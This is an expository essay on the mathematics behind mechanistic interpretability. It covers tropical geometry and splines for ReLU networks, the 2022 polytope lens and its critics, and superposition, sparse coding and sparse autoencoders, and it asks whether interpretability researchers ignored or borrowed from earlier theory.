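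Reading reference lists by hand avoids a classifier's errors, but a few lists can't represent a field. *Zoom In* cited no theory in 2020. Less than two years later, a paper by some of the same researchers credited Dong and colleagues with an earlier version of one of its results. Circuit researchers appear to have either ignored theory or followed it, depending on which of the two papers one reads.

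A long reference list could also make the two fields seem to work together more than they do. Simon and colleagues discuss mechanistic interpretability at length and describe its findings as phenomena for theorists to explain. Their paper would raise any count of citations from theory to interpretability, but much of what they describe is cooperation they hope for, not work theorists have already done.

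## Tropical geometry, splines and the polytope proposal of 2022

Missing citations matter only if the uncited work would have helped. Tropical geometry and spline theory are a good test, because both describe ReLU networks exactly and interpretability researchers seldom use either. The blog post *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?* criticizes this neglect, arguing that researchers guess what a network's parts do from how they behave, although the weights already give an exact formula for the whole function. In 2022 one team tried to base interpretability on this mathematics but moved on within months.

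### Tropical polynomials

Tropical addition, written ⊕, takes the maximum of two numbers, and tropical multiplication, written ⊙, takes their ordinary sum. Many familiar rules of arithmetic still hold. For example, 2 ⊙ (3 ⊕ 5) and (2 ⊙ 3) ⊕ (2 ⊙ 5) both equal 7. But there is no tropical subtraction, because taking a maximum can't be undone.

Raising x to the power a means adding a copies of x, which gives ax. A tropical monomial c ⊙ xᵃ is therefore the straight line c + ax, and a tropical polynomial is the maximum of several lines, so its slope never decreases from left to right. The slope of the ramp f(x) = max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) falls from 1 to 0 at x = 1, so expressing the ramp requires dividing one tropical polynomial by another.

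The theorem of Zhang, Naitzat and Lim equates such fractions with ReLU networks that have integer weights. Half of it, that every such network is a tropical fraction, has a short proof. Suppose every input to a unit has the form P − Q, where P and Q are tropical polynomials. A weighted sum of such differences is another such difference, since a negative weight only swaps P and Q. ReLU also preserves the form, because

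max(P − Q, 0) = max(P, Q) − Q.

Repeating the two steps layer by layer turns the whole network into a single difference. Requiring integer weights is a mild restriction, since fractions can approximate any weights and multiplying by a common denominator turns them into integers. Later work such as *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) drops the requirement by using tropical signomials, which allow non-integer slopes.

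### Counting linear pieces

Tropical geometry turns the pieces of a function into the corners of a shape. Plot each line c + ax as the point (a, c). The two halves of the ramp have the tropical product

max(x, 0) + max(x − 1, 0) = max(0, x, x − 1, 2x − 1),

which bends wherever either half bends. Its four points, (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, −1) and (2, −1), are the corners of a parallelogram. Three of them lie along the top, one for each linear piece: x below 0, x between 0 and 1, and x above 1. The fourth corner belongs to the line x − 1, which is never the largest of the four.

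For a network with one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, the parallelogram becomes a zonotope, a shape made by adding m line segments together. The number of corners on its upper side, and so the number of linear regions, is at most

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from m. The ramp has m = 2 and d = 1, which gives 3. Thirty units with two inputs give at most 466.

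Depth multiplies this number. A layer can fold its input so that several parts of the input space land in the same place. Any bend that a later layer makes then appears once in each of those parts. By a formula that Guido Montúfar and colleagues worked out in 2014, the same thirty units arranged in three layers of ten can, with suitable weights, divide the plane into at least 35,000 regions. Matus Telgarsky then proved that shallow networks are at a disadvantage even when an approximation is acceptable. On sawtooth functions like the one with 512 teeth, a much shallower network stays a fixed average distance from the target unless it has exponentially many units. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about depth through tropical geometry. They said they aimed to show that tropical geometry could offer insights, not to improve on the best existing analysis.

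These results all concern the best possible weights. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found in 2019 that networks with typical weights have far fewer regions than the maximum. Interpretability researchers therefore had good reason to doubt that the theorems about depth described any particular trained network.

### Splines

A spline is a function made by joining simple pieces. Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, the engineer who led the Navy-funded theory project, described neural networks as splines in 2018. Their building block is the max-affine spline,

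s(x) = max over r of (aᵣ · x + bᵣ).

A max-affine spline with two pieces, 0 and w · x + b, is a ReLU unit. A layer applies several max-affine splines to the same input, and a network applies its layers in sequence. If the slopes are whole numbers, a max-affine spline is a tropical polynomial.

Spline theorists pay particular attention to which region an input falls in. Each region has a code, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The ramp has the codes 00, 10 and 11, but not 01, because no x is both below 0 and above 1. Inside a region, the network is one linear function plus a constant. The region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, though it may extend to infinity.

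This suggests a way to explain a network's answers. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) finds the region that contains an input and the linear function the network computes there. The function's coefficients give the exact effect of a small change to each input value. All inputs in the region get the same explanation. The method describes what the network computes near an input, but not what the hidden units contribute or represent.

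### The polytope lens

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in March 2022, brought these ideas to mechanistic interpretability that September. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed that linear regions are better units of description than neurons or directions.

They objected to the alternatives, neurons and directions, for two reasons. Neurons often mix meanings, and directions can't fully avoid this under superposition. The meaning of a direction can also depend on how large the activations along it are. When the team scaled up the hidden activations for a photo of a cougar without changing their direction, the network's classification changed to "cheetah", whereas in a purely linear network it would have stayed the same.

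Two polytopes that share a wall have codes that differ in one unit, so the network transforms them similarly unless that unit has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes that the network transforms similarly. They drew three predictions from this idea and tested them on InceptionV1 and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

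The first was that small regions would have one meaning each, even where a direction has several. They grouped nearby activations automatically and found that most groups had a single meaning, such as DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Grouping the on-off codes worked too, although the codes discard the sizes of the activations. But when they used a standard method to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2, those directions also mostly had one meaning each, so the experiment isn't evidence for regions over directions. A commenter on the post added that it is unsurprising for a model to give similar texts similar activations. A harder test would be to take one ambiguous direction and check whether its meanings separate into clusters along it.

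The second prediction was that walls would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure density, the team counted the units that switched between two images and divided by the distance between the two images' activations. The trained network showed the expected difference, which was small but statistically very clear and grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show it.

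The third prediction, that scaling an activation would change the network's answer where walls are dense, mostly failed. A dense shell of walls lay about halfway between the activation and zero, even along random directions, but many changes of answer came much further out, where walls were sparse. The team concluded that walls mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

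The proposal had a bigger problem, which the team acknowledged. Directions can be added together, so a researcher can break an activation into features and explain each separately, but nobody knew how to do this with polytopes. One commenter asked how to find what photos of sunny days have in common and combine it with a photo of a duck. The reply called this one of the main questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful, and suggested looking for directions among the codes. In the post itself, the team wrote that it was not sure whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

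### What it cited and what came next

Black and colleagues presented the polytope lens as an idea taken from deep learning theory. They credited Balestriero and Baraniuk, and cited Hanin and Rolnick and earlier work on counting regions. Their reference list includes a textbook on approximation theory but nothing on tropical geometry, and it omits the 2018 paper that had already used polytopes to explain networks. They wrote that the geometric view had gone "largely unnoticed" in much of interpretability, especially in work on language models.

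Leading interpretability researchers noticed it this time. In the acknowledgments, the team thanks Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and Nelson Elhage for their input, but not the two spline theorists whose work it relied on most.

Two months later, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) called the current practical use of polytopes "negligible", because the work didn't let researchers do anything new. The company also thought it had spent too long polishing the project. It judged all its work by whether it helped solve AI alignment quickly, and most of its other work failed that test too, so its verdict is weaker evidence about whether polytopes could have been useful after ten years of work.

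Some of the same people then turned to sparse autoencoders. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* showed that the method could recover known directions hidden in artificial data. This returned the focus to directions, and much of the field followed.

The new tool, a sparse autoencoder with one ReLU layer followed by a linear map, was itself a spline. For any fixed set of active features, it computes one linear function plus a constant, and the inputs that activate exactly that set form a polytope. But only a few entries in each code are 1, and each entry stands for a direction that a person can try to name. In effect, researchers kept a division into polytopes but chose one they could break down into separate features, which they could not do with Conjecture's polytopes.

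Sharkey later grew dissatisfied with sparse autoencoders too. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, Sharkey told Daniel Filan (2025) about a method that splits up a network's parameters instead of its activations. The method looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Sharkey said this focuses more on a network's computations than on their results. That was also an aim of the polytope work, although the new method doesn't use regions.

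### Vaintrob's objections

Dmitry Vaintrob, whose graduate work was close to tropical geometry, made the most detailed case against these approaches in *On polytopes*, a forum post that began as a Slack chat and that he describes as "slightly ranty".

One objection is that there are too many regions. A layer that applies ReLU separately to each of d inputs already has 2ᵈ regions, because each input can be positive or negative. For d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, that is more than 10²³¹. Balestriero and Yann LeCun had published an algorithm that lists regions in time proportional to their number, but with this many regions it would take far too long. Even studying one region completely is hopeless, according to Vaintrob, because questions such as how many edges it has are known or believed to be computationally intractable in high dimensions.

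This rules out a complete catalogue, but Conjecture never proposed one. Its team computed codes only for sampled activations, which takes one run of the network per input. Anyone studying behaviour on real data can also ignore regions that no data reaches. The objection is more serious for anyone who hopes to guarantee a network's behaviour on every possible input.

Vaintrob's stronger point is that individual regions are mostly noise. Suppose someone draws a sine curve by picking random points on it and joining them with straight lines. The lengths of the lines depend mainly on which points the person picked. A ReLU network that approximates a smooth function also has to put its bends somewhere, and their exact positions may mean just as little.

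Averages over many regions can still be informative. A straight segment spanning a width h of a curve with second derivative f″ is off by at most about h²|f″|/8. To keep the error under 0.001, segments can be about 0.09 wide near the top of the sine curve, where |f″| is 1, and twice as wide where |f″| is a quarter. An efficient approximation therefore has more segments where the function curves more. Vaintrob concludes that the density of polytopes is a rough measure of curvature, and that researchers would do better to study curvature directly.

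The noise argument depends on the target function being smooth. The ramp is a counterexample, since its bends at 0 and 1 are part of the target. Vaintrob allows that, on a larger scale, a trained classifier may similarly become roughly piecewise linear in a way that follows its classes. For most image and text tasks, nobody knows the target function, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

### Replies from two commenters

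Two commenters defended tropical geometry, though neither claimed expertise. One, who joked about being its only fan in AI alignment, said that writing a network as a difference of two convex functions could help because convex functions are much easier to analyse. This commenter found Vaintrob's comparison with looking for DNA patterns in the stars badly overconfident, and thought only a specialist who worked on the question in depth could settle it.

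David Holmes, who works in a neighbouring area of geometry, suggested polyhedral currents as a better measurement than density. They record how much the slope changes at each wall as well as where the walls are. The ramp's slope changes by +1 at 0 and −1 at 1. Adding a unit that changed the slope by only 0.001 would create a third wall, which would count as much as the other two in the density but have almost no weight in the current.

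Vaintrob answered that ordinary calculus can also approximate smooth functions. Vaintrob still saw two mismatches: algebraic geometry deals poorly with long chains of functions, especially approximate ones, and its basic quantities are exact. A geometer would find it strange, for example, to say that a polynomial has a degree of about 5. The first commenter replied that some famous theorems in algebraic geometry are in effect statements about averages.

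Vaintrob offered to reconsider if tropical geometry produced a non-trivial prediction about machine learning, or had at least been useful in linear programming, where piecewise linear functions are also central. Holmes found a paper that applies it to the complexity of linear programming, which seems to meet the second condition, although Holmes left open whether the example was convincing. Nobody in the thread offered a non-trivial prediction about machine learning.

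### Smooth activations, normalization and attention

Most current language models are not ReLU networks, so the theorem about tropical fractions doesn't apply to them as it stands. How much this matters depends on the part of the model.

Smooth activation functions are the least serious problem for the polytope description. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below z. At z = 3 it gives 2.996 instead of ReLU's 3, while at z = 0.5 it gives 0.35 instead of 0.5. The two functions nearly agree far from the threshold, but near it GELU replaces the sharp boundary between regions with a gradual transition. Balestriero and Baraniuk extended their theory to such functions by replacing each 0 or 1 in a code with a probability. Because GPT-2's regions have no sharp edges, the on-off codes that Black and colleagues computed for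 it are approximations. The Llama models and many others also multiply two functions of the input together inside each layer, so even with sharp edges the pieces would be quadratic rather than linear.

Normalization weakens one of Conjecture's original arguments. GPT-2 rescales its activations to a fixed length before each layer, so lengthening a vector doesn't change what the layer computes. *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* concludes that each direction always falls in a single region of the next layer. The cougar problem came from InceptionV1, which doesn't rescale its activations before each layer.

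The regions still exist, however, and now divide the surface of a sphere. Adding a second feature can move a vector from one region to another. As a simplified example, rescaling (3, 0) to length 1 gives (1, 0), which switches on a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.8). If another feature adds (0, 3), the rescaled vector is about (0.71, 0.71) and the unit switches off, although the first feature is as strong as before. Conjecture itself later wrote in *Re-Examining LayerNorm* that neither directions nor polytopes were much help in understanding normalization.

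Attention is the hardest part of a language model to describe with polytopes, because it multiplies activations from different positions together and passes the results through softmax, which turns scores into proportions. Black and colleagues left open how to define polytopes for attention. Directions don't depend on the activation function or on exact linear pieces, so researchers had a practical reason to prefer them when interpretability moved from image networks to language models.

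### Results from region statistics

Region statistics have had some success in the way Vaintrob would expect. *On polytopes* discusses a paper in which Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues tracked region density during training. Early in training, regions cluster around the training examples. Later, the network becomes smoother around the examples, and the regions gather near the boundaries between classes.

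Vaintrob compares this to magnets glued to a trampoline, some pulled up and some down. At first each makes its own dent. As the tension spreads, whole areas rise or sink together, and the sharp curves move to the edges of those areas. An interpretability researcher could use this kind of change to detect when a network stops fitting individual examples and starts to generalize, without knowing what any unit represents.

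An overlapping group of researchers used similar statistics to detect toxic text. They measured how the units in a Llama model switched on and off, summarized the pattern for each input in a few numbers, and trained a small classifier on them. Vaintrob, who is unsure of having fully understood the method, suggests that it works because the model had been trained on human feedback to avoid toxic output. This kind of training may work partly by memorizing particular cases, which would leave the function more sharply curved around them. If so, density alone should account for much of the classifier's accuracy. That would be easy to test, but according to Vaintrob the researchers didn't try it.

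In both cases the statistics describe the network's behaviour around an input, like a temperature reading. They don't identify a circuit or a feature.

### Tropical work in 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians have kept working on ReLU networks, mostly on questions about exact representation. Fu (2025), in *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks*, used toric geometry, a related branch of algebraic geometry, to determine which functions a network with one hidden layer, no biases and rational weights can produce. *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2025) uses the tropical description of decision boundaries to design networks with smooth units, although the tropical theorem doesn't cover such networks.

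The most relevant question for interpretability may be which sets of weights produce the same function. The two ramp networks, f and g, have identical outputs but need different explanations. According to *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025), researchers have used polytopes and related objects to describe these sets for ReLU networks. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) studies the same problem. With a good answer, interpretability researchers would know when a network's behaviour determines its mechanism and when they have to examine its internals.

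Tropical geometry may also suit one part of recent language models, despite the objection about smooth activations. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores many small subnetworks and uses only the few with the highest scores. The total score of the best two out of eight is the largest sum among all 28 possible pairs, which makes it a tropical polynomial in the scores, whatever activation functions the subnetworks use. *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (2026) applies tropical geometry to these models, though it covers what they can represent, not what a trained router has learned.

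### Ignorance or choice?

As Black and colleagues noted, few interpretability researchers working on language models seem to have known about linear regions before 2022, which probably explains most of the neglect. Black and colleagues themselves apparently missed the earlier interpretability paper that used linear regions. Theorists gave interpretability researchers little reason to look, since the best-known results were about the largest possible number of regions and not about trained networks.

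After 2022, the case that researchers chose not to use these ideas is much stronger, at least for splines and polytopes. Prominent researchers had seen the polytope proposal, its tests were inconclusive, and its developers found another method that gave them features they could name. One commenter on the polytope post also objected that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence can't show what a network learned in training. Researchers who then preferred directions had good reasons, even if they had not read all of the spline literature.

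Tropical geometry itself has been tested much less. Conjecture used none of its algebra, and Vaintrob dismissed it mainly in a footnote and a comment thread. No specialist appears to have spent a year trying to explain a trained network with it. It is unlikely to explain whole language models, because it fits attention poorly and individual regions are noisy, but someone could try it on narrower questions about routers and about networks with the same outputs.

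## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the older mathematics of sparse coding

Interpretability researchers preferred directions to polytopes, but directions also raise a mathematical problem. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions must overlap, and a researcher has to work out which features produced a given activation. Neuroscientists, statisticians and signal-processing researchers had worked on this problem since the 1990s. Interpretability researchers knew much of this work and built on it, which they had not done with tropical geometry.

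### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to show that a network really can store features this way. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against, so the team, mostly at Anthropic, made up its own. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

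h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are dot products between these directions, so they measure how much one feature interferes with the estimate of another. Training minimizes the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues explained this by adapting a result from deep learning theory, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had derived for linear networks. Storing another feature lowers the loss, but its overlap with the other features raises it, and in a linear network the increase is always at least as large as the reduction.

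With the ReLU, the number of features a network stores depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored two at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The ReLU helps because it sets negative outputs to 0, so when only one feature is active, the network doesn't report a false value for the feature pointing the opposite way.

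The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why the change is sudden. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. If the network stores one feature and always outputs the average value, p/2, for the other, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both with W = [1, −1], the output is exactly right unless both features are active, when they partly cancel, and the expected loss is p²/3. Storing both is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, its expected loss is only about a ninth of the loss from storing one.

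Elhage and colleagues call this switch a phase change and found it both in trained networks and in a calculation like this one. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, in a published comment on the paper. When both features are common and important, he found a third arrangement, in which they share one direction.

### How many features fit

At most m directions in m dimensions can all be at right angles to each other. If small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions can grow exponentially with m, which is related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors averages 1/m, so a typical overlap in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 is about 0.036.

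Recovering the features is harder than fitting them in. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by representing red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three directions cancel, so adding the same amount of each changes nothing. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) therefore land on the same point. But if at most two of red, green and blue can be present, each point represents only one colour.

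Compressed sensing is the mathematics of such recovery, which David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and others developed in the mid-2000s. Suppose a vector has N entries, of which at most k are not zero. About k log(N/k) measurements are enough to recover it, if the measurements satisfy certain conditions, which random ones usually do. For N = 10,000 and k = 10, that is

10 × ln(10,000/10) ≈ 69,

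before constants. In simulations, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found a constant of about 2, which would make it 138. So few measurements can be enough because there is not much to find out. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten entries out of 10,000, and it takes only 111 bits to specify one of them.

Elhage and colleagues drew this connection themselves. A compressed sensing algorithm can use any amount of computation to recover the features, while the toy model has only a single layer, so whatever is impossible for the algorithm is also impossible for the model. In an appendix, they used a known lower bound to prove that m must be at least proportional to k log(n/k) if the model recovers its inputs accurately and W meets one of the standard conditions.

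This limits superposition more than the exponential number of directions suggests. If each feature is active one time in a thousand, about ten of 10,000 features are active at once, and the network needs about 69 dimensions, again ignoring constant factors. With 20,000 features, about twenty are active and the network needs twice as many dimensions, about 138. A network can store far more features than it has dimensions only if the features are very rarely active.

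### Sparse coding for images and words

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known. An interpretability researcher has only the activations and must find both the directions and how strongly each is active. This problem is known as dictionary learning or sparse coding. Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on it in 1996 with photographs of natural scenes, and their method learned patterns like those that simple cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the objective as

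Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁ ).

The columns of D are the directions, and αᵢ is the code for example xᵢ, a list of how strongly each direction is active. The term ‖αᵢ‖₁ is a penalty that adds up the absolute values in the code, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Algorithms typically alternate between finding the best codes with D fixed and improving D with the codes fixed.

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues at Princeton applied sparse coding to word embeddings such as Word2Vec's. They studied words with several senses, such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Under a simplified model of how people produce text, they proved that such a word's vector is roughly an average of the vectors its separate senses would have, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If three quarters of the uses of "tie"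 were about clothing and the rest about sport, its vector would be roughly 0.75 times the clothing vector plus 0.25 times the sports vector.

They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous ones. The predicted and learned vectors had an average cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) of about 0.9 with ten pairs and above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs. They then used sparse coding to represent the whole vocabulary with about 2,000 directions, which they named "atoms of discourse". The main atoms in "tie" were close to words for clothes and words for sports results.

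### The sparse autoencoder

Sparse coding solves a new optimization problem for every input, which is slow with billions of activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to guess the code in one step:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d.

Here x is an activation vector from the network under study, f(x) is its code, and the columns of W_d are the directions. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

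The first term favours an accurate copy, and the second term, the penalty, favours a code with few active features. The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. If one feature of strength a is active and its direction has length 1, the best code is a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 a feature of strength 1 appears as 0.9. Statisticians had described this side effect in the 1990s.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, including one for Arabic script and one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. To check that the features weren't accidents of one run, the team repeated the process on a second model trained from a different random start. The median correlation between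 a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

The Anthropic team had tried several classic dictionary learning methods but deliberately chose a weaker method, the sparse autoencoder, partly because it could handle far more data. The team also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model's own layers couldn't extract, since those layers are about as simple as the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues consider this limit on the encoder too restrictive, because activations in a deep model result from many layers of computation.

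The team also gave up on training language models without superposition. Neurons in such models can still respond to unrelated things. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model therefore does better when the neuron mixes two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

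### Why one step falls short

In the colour example, a one-step encoder can get the strengths of the colours wrong. The encoder takes the dot product of a point with each of the three colour directions and then applies ReLU. Pure red gives (1, −½, −½), which becomes (1, 0, 0), the correct answer. Red plus green gives (½, ½, −1), which becomes (½, ½, 0), so the encoder finds the right colours but at half their strength. Full sparse inference would look for two colours that add up to the point, and would get (1, 1, 0).

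O'Neill and colleagues proved that no choice of encoder weights avoids this problem, even when compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible. When a single feature is active, every other entry must be zero or negative before the ReLU. When two features are active, the encoder adds their responses, so the strengths are correct only if neither feature changes the other's entry. The same holds for every pair, so no feature can change any other feature's entry. But then the encoder would be recovering N independent numbers from fewer than N measurements, which is impossible. The encoder's shortfall is known as the amortization gap.

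The theorem requires recovering the exact strength of every feature in every possible sparse input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who work on frames (sets of vectors with more members than dimensions), study an easier problem, in which features are either on or off and the single layer of the toy model only has to identify which are on. If features switch on at random and their directions are suitably spread, the layer succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log n active features in d dimensions. If it has to succeed for every possible combination, the limit is about √d, because interference between random features mostly cancels but in the worst combination it all adds up. For example, 50 directions in 25 dimensions can be spread so evenly that every overlap is 1/7 in size. The layer then correctly identifies any three active features, and some combinations of six.

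In simulations with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding matched the true codes more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder did. They then compared methods on GPT-2 by having a language model describe each feature and a second copy use the description to predict which examples would activate it. The median score was about 0.6 for a standard sparse autoencoder and 0.83 for one with an extra layer in its encoder. Full sparse coding also scored only about 0.6, which they attribute to poor tuning. If they are right, the comparison is weak evidence about sparse coding, and the success of the extra layer still needs an explanation.

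A better encoder may not be enough if the autoencoder has learned the wrong directions. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that replacing the encoder with classic compressed sensing algorithms can close the gap. But *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found on artificial data that a better algorithm using the autoencoder's directions still did worse than an algorithm that learned its own directions. The sparse autoencoders' correlation with the true codes stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, even with more than enough measurements. Both findings can be true, because a method can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions.

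### When the true features can be found

Several theorems describe when recovery should work. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder can fully recover the true features when they are extremely sparse and their directions have no positive overlaps, but generally cannot otherwise. The colours meet these conditions when only one is present at a time. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine the features if each example contains only a few features and their directions are nearly at right angles, even when the number of features is unknown.

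Even when the data have a unique answer, training may not find it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studies spurious minima, which are wrong solutions where training can get stuck. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two trained autoencoders nearly agree on both directions and codes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

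Real activations are probably less favourable than the theorems assume. Some features are much more common than others, and when O'Neill and colleagues included this in their simulations, the methods' agreement with the ground truth fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Their simulated features were also independent, while real concepts often occur together. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that the assumption of independence splits up concepts in image models. Some features with a clear meaning also seem to need several dimensions rather than a single direction.

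### Tests on practical tasks

Practical tests changed many researchers' minds. In the 2025 Google DeepMind test that Hendrycks cited, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used prompts that differed from those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simple baseline that finds one direction from labelled examples.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on other tasks, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, and found that simple methods gave similar results. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers, who had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, recall that early results kept looking promising until they found a strong enough baseline.

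These failures don't show which of the theory's assumptions is wrong. A probe is trained on labeled examples of a concept, while a sparse autoencoder has to find every feature without labels. Even a sparse autoencoder that recovered all the true directions might only match a good probe on a labeled concept. Its advantage, if it has one, should be in finding concepts nobody thought to label, which these tests mostly didn't measure. The results are therefore better evidence about whether sparse autoencoders are useful than about whether networks use superposition.

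### Computing with overlapping features

Compressed sensing is about recovering a signal, but a network also has to compute with its features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks, with 40 neurons, to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the networks handled more features than they had neurons, with some error.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues including Lawrence Chan and Dmitry Vaintrob, the critic of polytopes, works out how much computation a network can do in superposition. They constructed a one-layer network that takes m on-off features and approximately computes, for every pair, whether both are on. It uses about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and m^(2/3) is 100. The construction works even if the inputs are themselves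 in superposition. Errors would normally build up from layer to layer, so they added error-correcting layers. With these, a deep network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower bound on the neurons needed to compute features in superposition. For a broad class of problems, computing m′ features takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons, while storing them can take as few as log m′. For a million features, that is about 3,700 neurons to compute them and 14 to store them, ignoring constant factors. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 1,000 neurons, that limit is about 145,000 features, compared with about 32,000 from the d^1.5 construction.

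This limit comes from how much information the weights must hold to specify one function among many, so it applies when the network must compute a particular, arbitrary selection of pairs. Computing all 499,500 pairs with about 100 neurons doesn't break the limit, because "every pair" is a single fixed function and the weights don't have to encode a selection.

For interpretability researchers, these results imply that the number of directions that fit in a layer is a poor guide to how many features the network uses, because a network can store far more features than it can compute. Adler and Shavit suggest the number of parameters as a better guide.

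### Scaling laws from superposition

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of the toy model to explain why. If the network stores only the most common features, its loss comes from the features it drops and depends on how common they are. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, the total frequency of all features after the first m is roughly proportional to 1/√m. Doubling the width, which doubles m, therefore cuts the loss by about 30%.

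If the network stores all the features with overlaps, the loss comes from interference instead. The average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width halves the loss, whatever the exact feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and the models' losses matched the prediction, as did the published Chinchilla scaling law. This is good evidence for the explanation, although a different mechanism could produce the same exponent.

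Later work has extended the study of superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines when the toy model drops some features and when it stores all of them. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) applies this idea from interpretability to a theoretical question, how the loss falls during training. It cites Olah's work on circuits alongside the tangent kernel and Yang and Hu's feature-learning limit, and notes that kernel-based theories often leave out the limited width that forces features to overlap.

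### What was borrowed and what was new

Interpretability researchers openly borrowed from dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues described finding the features of a trained network as a fairly standard sparse coding problem. They cited Olshausen and Field and thanked Piotr Indyk for advice on how their results might connect to his field. Indyk had helped prove the lower bound they used. Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), called their task equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, and Bricken and colleagues called the two mathematically identical.

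The clearest case of reinvention is the work on word senses. Arora and colleagues showed in 2016 that several meanings can share one learned vector as a weighted sum, and that sparse coding can separate them. *Toy Models of Superposition* discusses word embeddings but doesn't cite their paper, and it states that its authors knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in neural networks. They could still argue that an ambiguous word is a special case. A year after *Toy Models*, Bricken and colleagues, including several of the same people, credited Arora's paper.

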